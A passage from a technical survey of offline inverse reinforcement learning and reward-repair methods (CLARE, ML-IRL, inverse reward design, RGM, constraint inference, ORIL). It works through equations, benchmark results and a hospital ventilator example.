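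CLARE uses a small set of expert data and a larger, more varied set of lower quality. It first trains several models of the environment on all the data. It then alternates between improving a policy inside the models and updating the reward to reduce

L(r) = Z E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_all[βr] + Zψ(r)

The first average is over states and actions that the current policy visits in the models, so reducing L lowers the reward there. The second raises the reward on expert data. The third raises or lowers it on individual records according to their weights β(s,a). The last term keeps rewards small. Z is a scaling factor.

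The weights come from a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the expert. Let J be the average discounted reward per step, with rewards between −1 and 1. Then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ [2γ/(1 − γ)] × (model error where π goes) + 2D(π, records) + 2D(records, π_E)

Here D measures the difference between two visitation distributions, and "records" means the expert's recorded visits. A policy that stays close to these records keeps the second term small, but the first term can be large if the models are unreliable there. Shifting 1% of the policy's visits elsewhere adds at most 0.02 to the second term, so the shift is worthwhile if it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second.

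In practice, the designer sets a limit u on the models' uncertainty. Expert records above the limit lose their weight, and CLARE shares that weight equally among all records below it, whoever produced them. Suppose there are 100 expert records and 900 others:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Expert records above the limit | 20 | 80 |
| Expert records below the limit | 20 fewer than 100, or 80 | 20 |
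| Other records below the limit | 420 | 480 |
| Share of the final weight on other behaviour | 17% | 77% |

In the second case, the learner mainly imitates the lower-quality data. This can easily happen if the models are trained mostly on that data, because they are then most reliable in the states the poorer policies visited.

Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, including the four-legged Ant. With 10,000 transitions in total, CLARE had the highest score in 11 of 12 combinations of robot and data. It beat behaviour cloning in all 12, scoring 4,975 against 242 on halfcheetah with expert data only. The next table shows how CLARE's score changed with the data.

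| Robot | 5,000 expert | With 5,000 random added | With 5,000 medium added | Medium policy's own score | 10,000 expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,858 | 2,974 | 3,613 | 3,496 | 4,991 |
| Hopper | 1,886 | 1,892 | 2,135 | 1,423 | 2,605 |
| Ant | 1,978 | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,969 | 3,940 |
| Halfcheetah | 1,714 | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,668 | 4,975 |

Medium data helped on every robot, while random data made little difference or did harm. On three of the four robots, the score with medium data was within 5% of the medium policy's score, as one would expect if CLARE had largely imitated the added data. Reaching expert level took many more demonstrations. With 50,000 medium transitions, CLARE scored 4,754 on halfcheetah when given 2,000 expert transitions and 10,930 when given 50,000 expert transitions.

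The limit u also needs tuning. On walker with random data, raising u from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the score from 2,990 to 1,083. For each combination, Yue and colleagues tried three values and kept the one that scored best in the simulator, but a hospital would have no simulator scores to use for this choice.

### Maximum likelihood with a cautious model

Later in 2023, Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, used a second dataset in a different way. It trains the model of the environment, but the reward has to explain only the expert's actions. Their method, offline ML-IRL, looks for the reward parameters θ that make those actions most likely:

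maximise E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

The policy π_θ is optimal in the learned model for the reward r_θ(s,a) + U(s,a) plus a bonus for varied choices. U is a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. The bonus makes π_θ noisily rational, as described earlier.

Economists have fitted the same kind of policy to people's choices since the 1980s. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* proves that the standard models in economics and machine learning are identical. Economists attribute variation in choices to influences that the analyst cannot see, while machine learning researchers attribute it to a preference for variety. Records of states and actions cannot show which explanation is right. The difference matters in a hospital, where a doctor who departs from the usual treatment may have a good reason that the chart omits.

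Each round of offline ML-IRL improves the policy inside the model, simulates a trajectory with it and picks one of the expert's. It then changes θ to raise the total reward of the expert's trajectory and lower that of the simulated one. For a linear reward, this amounts on average to

w ← w + α(μ_E − μ_π)

where α is the step size. In the driving example, suppose the weights are (1, −0.5), the simulated policy is the pushy one and α is 0.01. The first update gives (0.8, −0.68) and the second gives (0.6, −0.86). The penalty for tailgating is now 1.43 times the weight on speed. This is above the break-even ratio of 1.11, so the best policy is the patient one.

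Zeng and colleagues prove that the model has to be accurate only for the states and actions the expert visits. If there is enough data of that kind, the expert fits the assumptions and the reward is linear, the learned policy comes close to the expert's. The guarantee is about behaviour, so it doesn't resolve the usual ambiguity about the reward. The reward r_θ was also fitted together with the penalty U, so it may be too high in unfamiliar states if someone later uses it alone.

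In the experiments, each method received between one and ten expert trajectories of 1,000 steps. ValueDICE is an imitation method that matches the expert's visitation distribution. The figures are average scores over six training runs.

| Robot | Expert trajectories | ML-IRL, medium data | ML-IRL, medium-expert data | CLARE, medium-expert data | ValueDICE | Cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
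| Hopper | 1 | 1,751 | 3,366 | 3,071 | 2,418 | 844 | 3,534 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2,461 | 3,351 | 3,167 | 3,443 | 3,237 | 3,513 |
| Halfcheetah | 1 | 7,690 | 10,812 | 293 | −176 | 2,799 | 12,108 |
| Halfcheetah | 10 | 7,706 | 11,276 | 2,021 | 3,249 | 4,936 | 12,156 |
| Walker | 1 | 4,122 | 4,049 | 549 | 1,795 | 1,248 | 5,284 |
| Walker | 10 | 4,195 | 4,364 | 3,246 | 3,047 | 2,823 | 5,366 |

Offline ML-IRL did much better than the alternatives on halfcheetah and walker, especially with a single demonstration. On hopper, behaviour cloning with ten demonstrations beat ML-IRL when ML-IRL's model was trained on medium data. The comparison favours ML-IRL because it had at least a million extra transitions, whereas cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations.

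Zeng and colleagues blame CLARE's low scores on the weighting described above, which makes it imitate the other data when there are few demonstrations and a great deal of other data. The size of the gap is hard to judge because results for the same method vary so much between the two papers. With 10,000 expert transitions, cloning scored 4,936 on halfcheetah in Zeng and colleagues' paper and 242 in the CLARE paper. On hopper, cloning scored 3,237 in Zeng and colleagues' paper, more than the 2,605 CLARE scored in the CLARE paper. The two groups collected their demonstrations differently, but a discrepancy this large suggests that the quality of the baseline can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

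### Learning without a model

Learning a model of the environment takes a lot of computation, and the model can be wrong, so several methods avoid using one. IQ-Learn (2021) learns a single value function, Q, that determines both the policy and the reward. Zeng and colleagues object that the reward it recovers depends heavily on the environment's dynamics. AVRIL, a Bayesian method also from 2021, learns an approximate probability distribution over rewards together with a policy. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the reward as random, which is useful for studying people or animals that care about risk, and reports the best results so far on offline robot-control tasks.

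Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, alternates between two steps that use only recorded transitions. The first holds the reward fixed and learns Q with CQL, one of the pessimistic algorithms in the survival-instinct experiments. The second holds Q fixed and fits the reward to

r(s,a) ≈ Q(s,a) − γ log Σ_a′ exp Q(s′,a′)

This is the value of an action minus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

Park set out to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions. But while Q is fixed, that likelihood does not depend on the reward, so its gradient is zero and the regression has to take its place. The regression alone teaches the learner nothing about the expert. If Q were the exact value function for the current reward, the formula would simply return that reward. The new information comes from CQL's penalty, which is proportional to the average over recorded actions of

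log Σ_a′ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)

This is the negative log-probability of the recorded action a under a noisily rational policy, so by reducing it, the first step in effect maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions. However, the average covers the whole dataset, so if most of the records come from poor policies, the penalty raises the value of their actions too.

Park compared BiCQL-ML with behavioral cloning, ValueDICE and the adversarial imitation method DAC on four simulated robots. With one expert trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on three robots, and ValueDICE was slightly ahead on halfcheetah. With ten, ValueDICE came close to BiCQL-ML on halfcheetah and hopper. Park reports the results only as learning curves. The comparison leaves out CLARE and offline ML-IRL, so it doesn't show whether doing without a dynamics model hurts performance. The test was also not fully offline, because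 after learning the reward from recorded data, Park used the simulator to train a new policy on it.

The newest method removes the loop altogether. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, begin by training a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. To do this, the policy learns in which direction to change any action to make it more typical of the expert. For a noisily rational expert, that is also the direction in which Q increases fastest. The method therefore proceeds in three stages:

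- It fits Q so that its slope matches the diffusion policy's directions and expert actions score above slightly altered ones.
- It estimates an offset for each state, because slopes show which actions are better but not how good the state is.
- It subtracts the discounted value of the next state from Q to get the reward.

On maze, kitchen, robot-hand and block-pushing tasks, the method took between a third and a half of the fastest baseline's training time and recovered rewards of similar or better quality. The second stage is delicate because errors in the offsets could mislead a learner in a new environment. They would do no harm in the original environment, since adding an offset c(s) to Q changes the reward by c(s) − γc(s′), which is potential-based shaping. The method also relies on small changes to continuous actions, so it does not apply directly to discrete choices, such as choosing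 between five drug doses.

### When an inferred reward is better than copying

Behaviour cloning needs none of this machinery. Its main weakness is compounding error, the build-up of small mistakes. Suppose a learner makes a mistake on 1% of steps while it is on the expert's path. The table compares a task in which it returns to the path immediately with one in which every step after the first mistake is also wrong.

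| Steps in the task | Expected mistakes, immediate recovery | Expected mistakes, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

A reward can help because it still tells the learner what to aim for once it has left the path. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, ask whether this holds when the learner cannot copy the expert exactly. A self-driving car has different sensors from a human driver, for example, and a robot has different joints from the person it imitates. ("Misspecification" here refers to the policies available to the learner, not to the reward.)

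Their algorithm infers a reward while practising in the environment, and restarts each attempt from states in the expert's data. If there are H steps and unlimited expert data, its average policy satisfies

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R|/n)

The last term, in which |R| is the number of candidate rewards, shrinks as the number of rounds n grows. The middle term depends on ε, the error in searching for a good policy, which more practice can reduce. Neither more rounds nor more practice reduces the first term, which measures how much improvement the learner misses in the expert's states, under the least favourable reward, because some actions are unavailable to it. If ε_Π stays small as tasks get longer, the total loss grows in proportion to H rather than H². Some condition of this kind is unavoidable because, without one, an algorithm needs about as many trials as there are policies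 in the worst case.

In one experiment, a simulated ant had to cross a maze with the expert's route blocked. In others, the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's. Behavioral cloning did poorly in all of these experiments. In the blocked maze, the only interactive method that succeeded restarted its practice from states in a second dataset, recorded by a policy that could follow the new route.

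An offline learner cannot practise like this, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Yue and colleagues' bound applies instead. Their J is an average per step, and converting it to a total multiplies the model error by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 at γ = 0.99. The loss can therefore still grow with the square of the effective horizon, but because of errors in the model rather than errors in copying.

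This exchange is worthwhile when demonstrations are scarce but other data on the effects of actions is plentiful. The clearest example is HalfCheetah with a single expert trajectory, where offline ML-IRL scores 7,690 even on medium data, compared with 2,799 for cloning. The exchange is a poor choice when the only data are the expert's own, because the model or value function then has to extrapolate to every action the expert didn't take.

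Sepsis treatment has some features of both cases. Clinicians see things that the chart omits, so a policy based only on the chart cannot copy their decisions exactly. The interactive methods that best handle this problem are too dangerous to use on patients. But each record has at most 20 steps and there are thousands of demonstrations, which limits how much copying errors can build up.

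## Repairing a specified reward with a few demonstrations

The methods in the previous section ignore any reward the designer has written, which wastes information because a flawed reward usually gets much right. The designer of the ventilator reward knows that long ventilation and reintubation are both bad, but may have weighted them wrongly or left something out of the formula. Other methods keep such a reward and try to repair it. The search for admissible rewards also started from the designer's proposal, but it could only reweight existing features.

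### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, and that the reward is good evidence only about those situations. Without using demonstrations, their method estimates which intended rewards could have led the designer to write the specified reward.

Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w a candidate for the intended weights. Let μ̃ be the feature totals that a policy trained on w̃ collects in the situations the designer considered. The model assumes that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

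P(w̃|w) ∝ exp(β w·μ̃)

Here β measures how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after seeing the written reward:

P(w|w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·μ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·μ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, so a candidate is not more probable just because it scores every behaviour highly.

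In the ventilator example, suppose the designer can write a reintubation penalty of 5, 15 or 25, each is equally likely to be the intended penalty, and β = 1. The designer writes 15 with only the usual patients in mind, for whom early weaning is best when the penalty is below 10. The last column is for the younger patients from an earlier example, whose break-even penalty is 20.

| Intended penalty | Chance of writing 15 | Posterior probability | Gain from weaning younger patients early |
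|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.49 | 0.43 | −0.5 |

The most probable intended penalty is 25, even though the designer wrote 15. Both penalties lead to usual practice for the patients the designer considered, so writing 15 is not evidence against intending 25. A designer who intends 25 also loses more by writing 5 than one who intends 15, and so makes that mistake less often.

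Calculating Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first samples a limited number of rewards. The second runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had supplied β demonstrations with the feature totals μ̃.

### Terrain the designer never considered

The test uses a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and tries out the reward on a map with 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to cross maps where 5% of the squares are lava, which the designer forgot to account for.

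In the simplest version, the reward has a feature for lava. No policy could touch lava on the first map, so the total for this feature is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The posterior for the lava weight is therefore as wide as the prior. The weight on grass affected the robot's route, so the posterior for that weight is narrower.

A second version simulates reward hacking. Two sensors identify the terrain and always agree on the first map. The designer puts all the weight on one of them, though a reward that used the other would have worked equally well. On the new maps, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes the written reward literally may head for the lava, whereas one that uses the posterior goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

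The harder versions have no lava feature. Instead, the robot receives 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depends on the terrain. When the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, inverse reward design still kept the robot out of most of the lava. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target before the method could account for its uncertainty.

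### Planning with an uncertain reward

Maximising the average reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty, so the posterior does not by itself make a robot careful. In the ventilator example, the average gain from weaning younger patients early is 0.25, so this approach leads to early weaning despite a 43% chance that it is a mistake.

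Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across the samples. They found it more robust to pick the worst weights separately at each step, because then no single sample has to assign low reward to every kind of terrain.

The worst case also depends on the reference point. Early weaning for younger patients has a worst case of −0.5 relative to usual practice, so the cautious choice is to keep usual practice. If early weaning is the reference instead, the cautious choice is early weaning, because usual practice then has a worst case of −1.5. In Lavaland, the best reference was the feature totals from the designer's own map, which made the robot fall back on familiar behaviour. Like the worst-case planners described earlier, such a robot avoids good things that are unfamiliar.

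This caution differs from the pessimism of offline algorithms, which depends on how many records there are. Suppose a hospital has thousands of records of pregnant patients, but the reward's designer never considered pregnancy. A pessimistic algorithm would rely on the reward for these patients because the data cover them well. Inverse reward design would not, provided someone specified which patients the designer had in mind. It would also need a model of how patients respond to treatment, and with a fixed dataset, that model has to come from the same records.

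Writing several rewards can narrow the posterior. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them, assuming that the designer's errors are independent. A designer who wrote one penalty for the usual patients and another for the younger ones would show whether the intended penalty is probably above or below 20. But the errors may not be independent, because someone who forgets sedation in one ward will probably forget it in the next. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates for the intended reward can include functions the designer could not have written, which helps if the true goal is more complicated than the available formulas.

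### Adding a correction to the reward

A different approach uses expert records to decide where the reward needs changing. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, call their method Reward Gap Minimization (RGM). They keep the specified reward and add a learned correction:

r̂(s,a) = r_spec(s,a) + Δr(s,a)

They measure the fault in a reward by its consequences. The reward gap is the difference between the visitation distribution of a policy trained on the reward and that of the best policy under the intended reward. The second distribution is unknown, so they substitute the visits in the expert records, d^E. The method then has two levels:

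outer level: choose Δr to minimise D(d^r̂ ‖ d^E)

inner level: d^r̂ maximises Σ_(s,a) d(s,a) r̂(s,a) − α D(d ‖ d^D)

D measures the difference between two distributions. The inner level is ordinary pessimistic learning with the corrected reward, where α controls how close the policy must stay to the dataset's distribution d^D. The outer level adjusts the correction until the policy's visitation distribution matches the expert's.

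To check where a policy goes without running it, Li and colleagues use the fact that a visitation distribution has to balance. The visits to each state must equal its share of starting states plus the discounted arrivals from other states. They attach a price V(s) to each of these conditions, a technique called Lagrangian duality. The price behaves like a value function, and the advantage of a recorded action is

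A(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, the prices are those that minimise

(1 − γ) E[V(s_0)] + α log E_data[exp(A(s,a)/α)]

and the solution to the inner level is

d^r̂(s,a) / d^D(s,a) ∝ exp(A(s,a)/α)

Everything on the right side of the formula comes from recorded transitions. The formula gives each transition a weight, and the weighted transitions represent the visits of a policy that has not been run. A second network learns to distinguish expert transitions from the rest, which gives an estimate of the ratio d^E/d^D, the other half of the comparison. The final policy is trained by a form of behaviour cloning that copies each recorded action in proportion to its weight. The method cannot deliberately choose an action that is missing from the data, because there is no transition containing that action to weight.

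Suppose that, for a single decision, half the ventilator records show early weaning, the experts choose usual practice 90% of the time, and α = 1. With a reintubation penalty of 5, early weaning scores 1 higher than usual practice, so the inner level chooses it 73% of the time. To match the experts' 90%, usual practice must score ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than early weaning, so the correction must add 3.2 in its favour. If the designer had set the penalty at 15, usual practice would already score 1 higher, and the correction would only need to add 1.2.

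Both corrections lead to the same policy. If the correction can take any form and the data cover the expert's behaviour, the outer level can match the expert perfectly, whatever reward the designer wrote. The specified reward affects the policy only because something limits the correction. Li and colleagues rescale the specified reward to a standard deviation of 1, keep the correction between −3 and 3, and train it with a learning rate a thousand times smaller than that of V. How much the designer's reward affects the policy therefore depends on settings like these.

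RGM is meant to preserve the correct parts of a specified reward. In a grid-world example, the specified reward penalised squares that were on fire, but also some harmless squares that the expert was willing to cross. With one expert path and 1,000 random ones, RGM removed the false penalties and still avoided the fires.

### Results with damaged rewards

Li and colleagues tested RGM on 12 D4RL datasets for hopper, halfcheetah and walker, with a single expert trajectory for each robot. They created partly correct rewards by reversing the sign of a random half of the recorded rewards, and wrong rewards by reversing the sign of all of them. TD3+BC is an offline algorithm that combines value learning with cloning. The figures are average scores on the true task.

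| Method | True rewards | Half reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| RGM | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |

RGM's performance barely dropped when half the rewards were reversed. When all the rewards were reversed, it did only slightly better than cloning the whole dataset, which scored 39.5 without using any reward. With true rewards it did a little worse than the standard algorithms, so the correction lowers performance when the reward needs no repair.

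RGM's score with wrong rewards looks less impressive beside the survival-instinct experiments. On six of the same datasets with reversed rewards, ATAC averaged 56 without any correction or demonstration, while RGM averaged 50. ATAC had other advantages, such as edited data and tuning in the simulator, but RGM's results still need a control with zero rewards to show how much of the recovery comes from the correction.

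More demonstrations helped, but slowly. RGM's average score was 51.4 with 10 expert trajectories, 56.5 with 40 and 70.6 with 80.

The sparse-reward tests gave a reward only for success. On two datasets from a maze that a four-legged robot must cross, RGM succeeded 13.7% and 3.3% of the time, while cloning and the three standard algorithms never succeeded. RGM had 30 successful expert trajectories here instead of one. Li and colleagues also left out a step that the developers of IQL and CQL normally use in this maze, which is to subtract 1 from every reward so that taking longer lowers the total reward. On two tasks for a robot arm, lifting a cube and moving a can, RGM beat the best alternative by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

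A designer who adds data from another task also borrows that task's rewards. For example, recordings of a robot running come with rewards for running, which are wrong if the goal is to stand. Across six such combinations of tasks, RGM averaged 667 out of a possible 1,000. A method that selects relevant data averaged 495, and a version of that method that sets the borrowed rewards to zero averaged 391. RGM had the best score on five of the six combinations. On the sixth, which used jumping data to teach a four-legged robot to walk, RGM scored 491 and the selection method scored 534.

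### Inferring an unwritten rule

Sometimes a specified reward captures the goal correctly but omits a prohibition. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) illustrates this with an expert who has to cross a river by one of two bridges. The reward favours the lower bridge because that route is shorter, but the expert takes the upper one because a lion is sitting on the lower. An observer who knows the reward and sees this choice can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

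Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. They assume that the expert is noisily rational and never breaks a set of rules C. If no demonstration ξ breaks the rules, the probability of the demonstrations is

P(demonstrations|C) = Π_ξ exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

where Z(C) adds up exp(R) over every permitted trajectory. If any demonstration breaks a rule, the probability is zero. The rewards in the numerator are fixed, so the best set of rules is the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible. In other words, it forbids the behaviour that an observer would most have expected from the reward but never saw.

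Suppose there is also a ford, and the rewards are −2 for the lower bridge, −4 for the upper bridge and −5 for the ford. Every expert takes the upper bridge.

| Forbidden | Lower bridge | Upper bridge | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Lower bridge | 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Lower bridge and ford | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Forbidding the lower bridge explains most of what the experts did. Forbidding the ford as well makes their behaviour certain, even if the ford is safe and merely slow. Without a restriction, the most likely set of rules always forbids everything the experts did not do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add rules one at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stop when the next would improve it by less than a set threshold.

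A test of this method used 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. A reward was first learned from walks without the obstacle, and the algorithm then used the walks around it to look for forbidden squares. The algorithm found the obstacle, but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three others.

When every demonstration must obey the rule, one careless expert is enough to rule out a real prohibition. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to environments with chance events and estimated the expert's tolerance for risk along with the rules. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. It also reports when there are too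 few demonstrations to reach the chosen level.

Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of rules with a neural network so the method could handle robots with continuous movements. One test reproduced the flaw in the boat race. An agent earned 3 points for each marked tile it drove onto, so it scored best by going back and forth over one tile instead of around the track. The method learned to prevent this from expert laps. Rules learned from a four-legged robot also worked for a different robot with its own reward, whereas the rules from two simpler methods were so restrictive that the new robot could hardly do its task. All of this required a simulator, and Anwar and colleagues named learning from logged data as a next step.

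In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object to judging whole trajectories. If a network gives each of 100 steps a 99% chance of being acceptable, the whole trajectory gets a 37% chance. An agent trained this way may avoid anything new, or accept a doubtful step because the trajectory's total reward is high. Their algorithm scores individual steps and rewards actions that lead back to familiar states, but it also trains by interacting with the environment.

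### Finding the rule in a fixed dataset

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the offline case as a stricter version of the problem and describes ICSDICE, a method by Quan and colleagues. ICSDICE uses records from the expert and from other policies, some of which may break the rule. It looks for behaviour in the other policies' records that would earn more reward than the expert did, and assigns a cost to the state-action pairs there that the expert avoided.

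Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object that collecting records of rule-breaking can itself be dangerous. Their method needs only expert records and works as follows:

- It trains a model of the environment on the expert's transitions.
- It takes a short stretch of the expert's actions, changes them slightly at random, and simulates both versions in the model.
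- If the changed version earns more, including an estimate of later rewards, it labels that version as breaking the rule.
- It trains a network to give these versions a positive cost and the expert's own actions a cost of zero or less.

The justification is a short proof. If the expert earned as much reward as the rule allows, any alternative that earns more must break the rule. The network's training also includes conditions from optimisation theory that tie the rule to places where the expert would have gone further for more reward had the rule not existed.

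Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in four small mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.71 for their method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. Every method marked exactly 15% of the map as forbidden, a percentage that a designer would find hard to choose without knowing the true forbidden area.

The next test used simulated robots and 50,000 expert transitions, 50 times as many as RGM had. ICSDICE also learned from 200,000 transitions from other policies. After learning a rule, each method removed the transitions that broke it and trained a policy on the rest. The violation count is the number of rule-breaking steps out of 1,000, averaged over ten runs.

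| Task | Reward, ICSDICE | Violations, ICSDICE | Reward, new method | Violations, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,257 | 87.5 | 1,130 | 2.8 |
| Ant, blocked area | 2,265 | 82.3 | 2,449 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, blocked area | 420 | 110.6 | 454 | 17.6 |

The new method reduced violations on all five robot tasks, by between 35% and 97%. ICSDICE's results varied widely between runs, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

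When the designer knows the form of the rule, a simpler version can estimate it from one trajectory. The true rule for two robots, halfcheetah and ant, was to stay above −3 on the horizontal axis. For halfcheetah, the simpler version estimated the limit at −2.98, compared with −1.23 for ICSDICE. For the ant, the simpler version estimated −2.05 and ICSDICE estimated −3.99. The two errors for the ant are almost equal in size, but the simpler version's estimate would keep the robot out of a safe strip, while ICSDICE's would let it into a forbidden one.

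### Blind spots that the experts share

Each method relies on a different part of the evidence:

| Method | What has to be right | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The behaviour the reward produced in the designer's test cases | Weights that made no difference in those cases |
| Reward Gap Minimization | Where the experts went | Any part of the reward, within the limits on the correction |
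| Inverse constraint learning | The whole reward, and the experts' obedience to the rule | A missing prohibition |

Suppose the hospital would prefer light sedation, but the ventilator reward omits this preference and the hospital's clinicians sedate heavily out of habit. RGM then raises the reward for heavy sedation because it is so common in the expert records. If a few other records show light sedation, RGM lowers the reward for it. The corrected reward ends up further from the intended one than the designer's original formula was.

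Maximum-likelihood constraint inference cannot learn a rule against heavy sedation when every demonstration includes it. It may even learn a rule against light sedation. If light sedation shortened ventilation, it would earn more of the specified reward than the clinicians' practice did, and the method of Zhang and colleagues would label it a violation. Their proof assumes that the experts missed no permitted improvement. When experts do miss one, the method forbids it, although offline learning is supposed to find such improvements.

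Inverse reward design does not use the clinicians' records as demonstrations, so the clinicians' habits affect the result less than what the designer notices or overlooks. If heavy sedation occurred in the designer's test cases and the designer overlooked it, the method treats it as evidence that heavy sedation is acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not allow for systematic errors of this kind. If sedation never varied in the test cases, the reward weight on sedation stays uncertain, and a planner that uses the familiar feature totals as its reference will keep sedation at the usual heavy level.

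Inverse constraint learning can also fail when the experts are right and the only error is a weight in the reward. Suppose the designer sets the reintubation penalty to 5 but intended 15. Early weaning would then earn more of the specified reward for the usual patients, but the clinicians keep them on the ventilator, so the method infers that early weaning is forbidden. That ban gives the right result for these patients. But if the hospital also applies it to younger patients, for whom early weaning is best even at a penalty of 15, it loses 0.5 in reward per patient. Correcting the penalty would have led to the right choice for both groups.

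Exposing a blind spot that the experts share requires evidence that does not treat their behaviour as the standard. The survey describes an algorithm by Papadimitriou and Brown that infers constraints from preferences between demonstrations. A reviewer who ranked the records of lightly sedated patients above the others could reveal a problem that the clinicians' demonstrations do not show, as long as the reviewer thought to consider sedation and the hospital had some such records.

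## Labelling logged data with a learned reward

A reviewer has time to judge only a small share of a hospital's records. To extend those judgements to the rest, researchers usually train a reward model, normally a neural network, on the few records with some supervision. They then use the model to assign a reward to every step of every record, and run an ordinary offline algorithm on the labelled data. The algorithm treats these estimates as measurements, so a mistake in the labels does the same damage as a mistake in a reward formula written by the designer.

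### Demonstrations against everything else

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, use demonstrations as the only supervision. Their method, ORIL, trains a classifier R(s) to give high scores to states from demonstrations and low scores to states from unlabelled records, by minimising

E_demo[−log R(s)] + E_unlabelled[−log(1 − R(s))]

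Some unlabelled records are successes, which can distort the learned reward. Suppose a quarter of the unlabelled states look just like demonstrated ones. For these states, the formula puts a weight of 1 on a high score and 0.25 on a low one, so the best score is 1/1.25 = 0.8. That would do little harm, because good states would still outrank bad ones. But a large network can memorise individual records instead of scoring them by what happens in them. It then reaches the lowest possible loss by giving 1 to every demonstration and 0 to every unlabelled record, including the successes.

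ORIL borrows a correction called positive-unlabelled learning. If a share η of the unlabelled states are good, their contribution to the second term can be estimated from the demonstrations and subtracted:

η E_demo[−log R(s)] + E_unlabelled[−log(1 − R(s))] − η E_demo[−log(1 − R(s))]

With η = 0.25, the weight on a low score for a good state becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the best score rises to 1. The correction cannot stop a network from memorising records, so ORIL also alters the inputs at random during training and fits the reward model to only half of the unlabelled data. The right η is normally unknown. Żołna and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the episodes in their robot-arm tasks were successful. Setting η too high pushes the scores of doubtful states towards 1.

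Another version of ORIL uses the first ten observations of each episode, which come too early to show any skill. If the classifier scores the demonstrators' opening observations higher than those from other episodes, it must be using an irrelevant cue, so training reverses the loss on these early observations.

The policy comes from an offline algorithm called CRR, which copies a recorded action only if a learned value function rates it above the policy's own choice. Each of the four robot-arm tasks had 8,000 episodes, of which between 161 and 298 served as demonstrations. On the sliding task, CRR had an average return of 312 with the true reward and 214 with ORIL's. Cloning the demonstrations gave 181 and cloning all the data gave 103. Żołna and colleagues also tried skipping the classifier and labelling demonstrations 1 and everything else 0, as a network that had memorised the data perfectly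 would. The return was then only 58.

### A few annotated time steps

A demonstration shows that someone completed the task, but not when. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) tried two ways of finding that moment in the same four tasks.

The method that takes less labelling effort assumes that success comes late in a demonstration. It labels each demonstrated step 0 up to a chosen time and 1 after it, and gives every unlabelled step a 0. It then splits the data in half, trains a classifier on each half, and uses each classifier to relabel the other half. Repeating this gradually replaces the crude labels with better ones.

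The other way is for a person to mark every time step of a few demonstrations as a success or a failure. With 16 to 47 annotated episodes per task, the policies did about as well as those trained on 181 to 371 demonstrations without annotations. This worked only if the training also included the unlabelled records, each given a label of zero. With the annotated episodes alone, the results were much less reliable.

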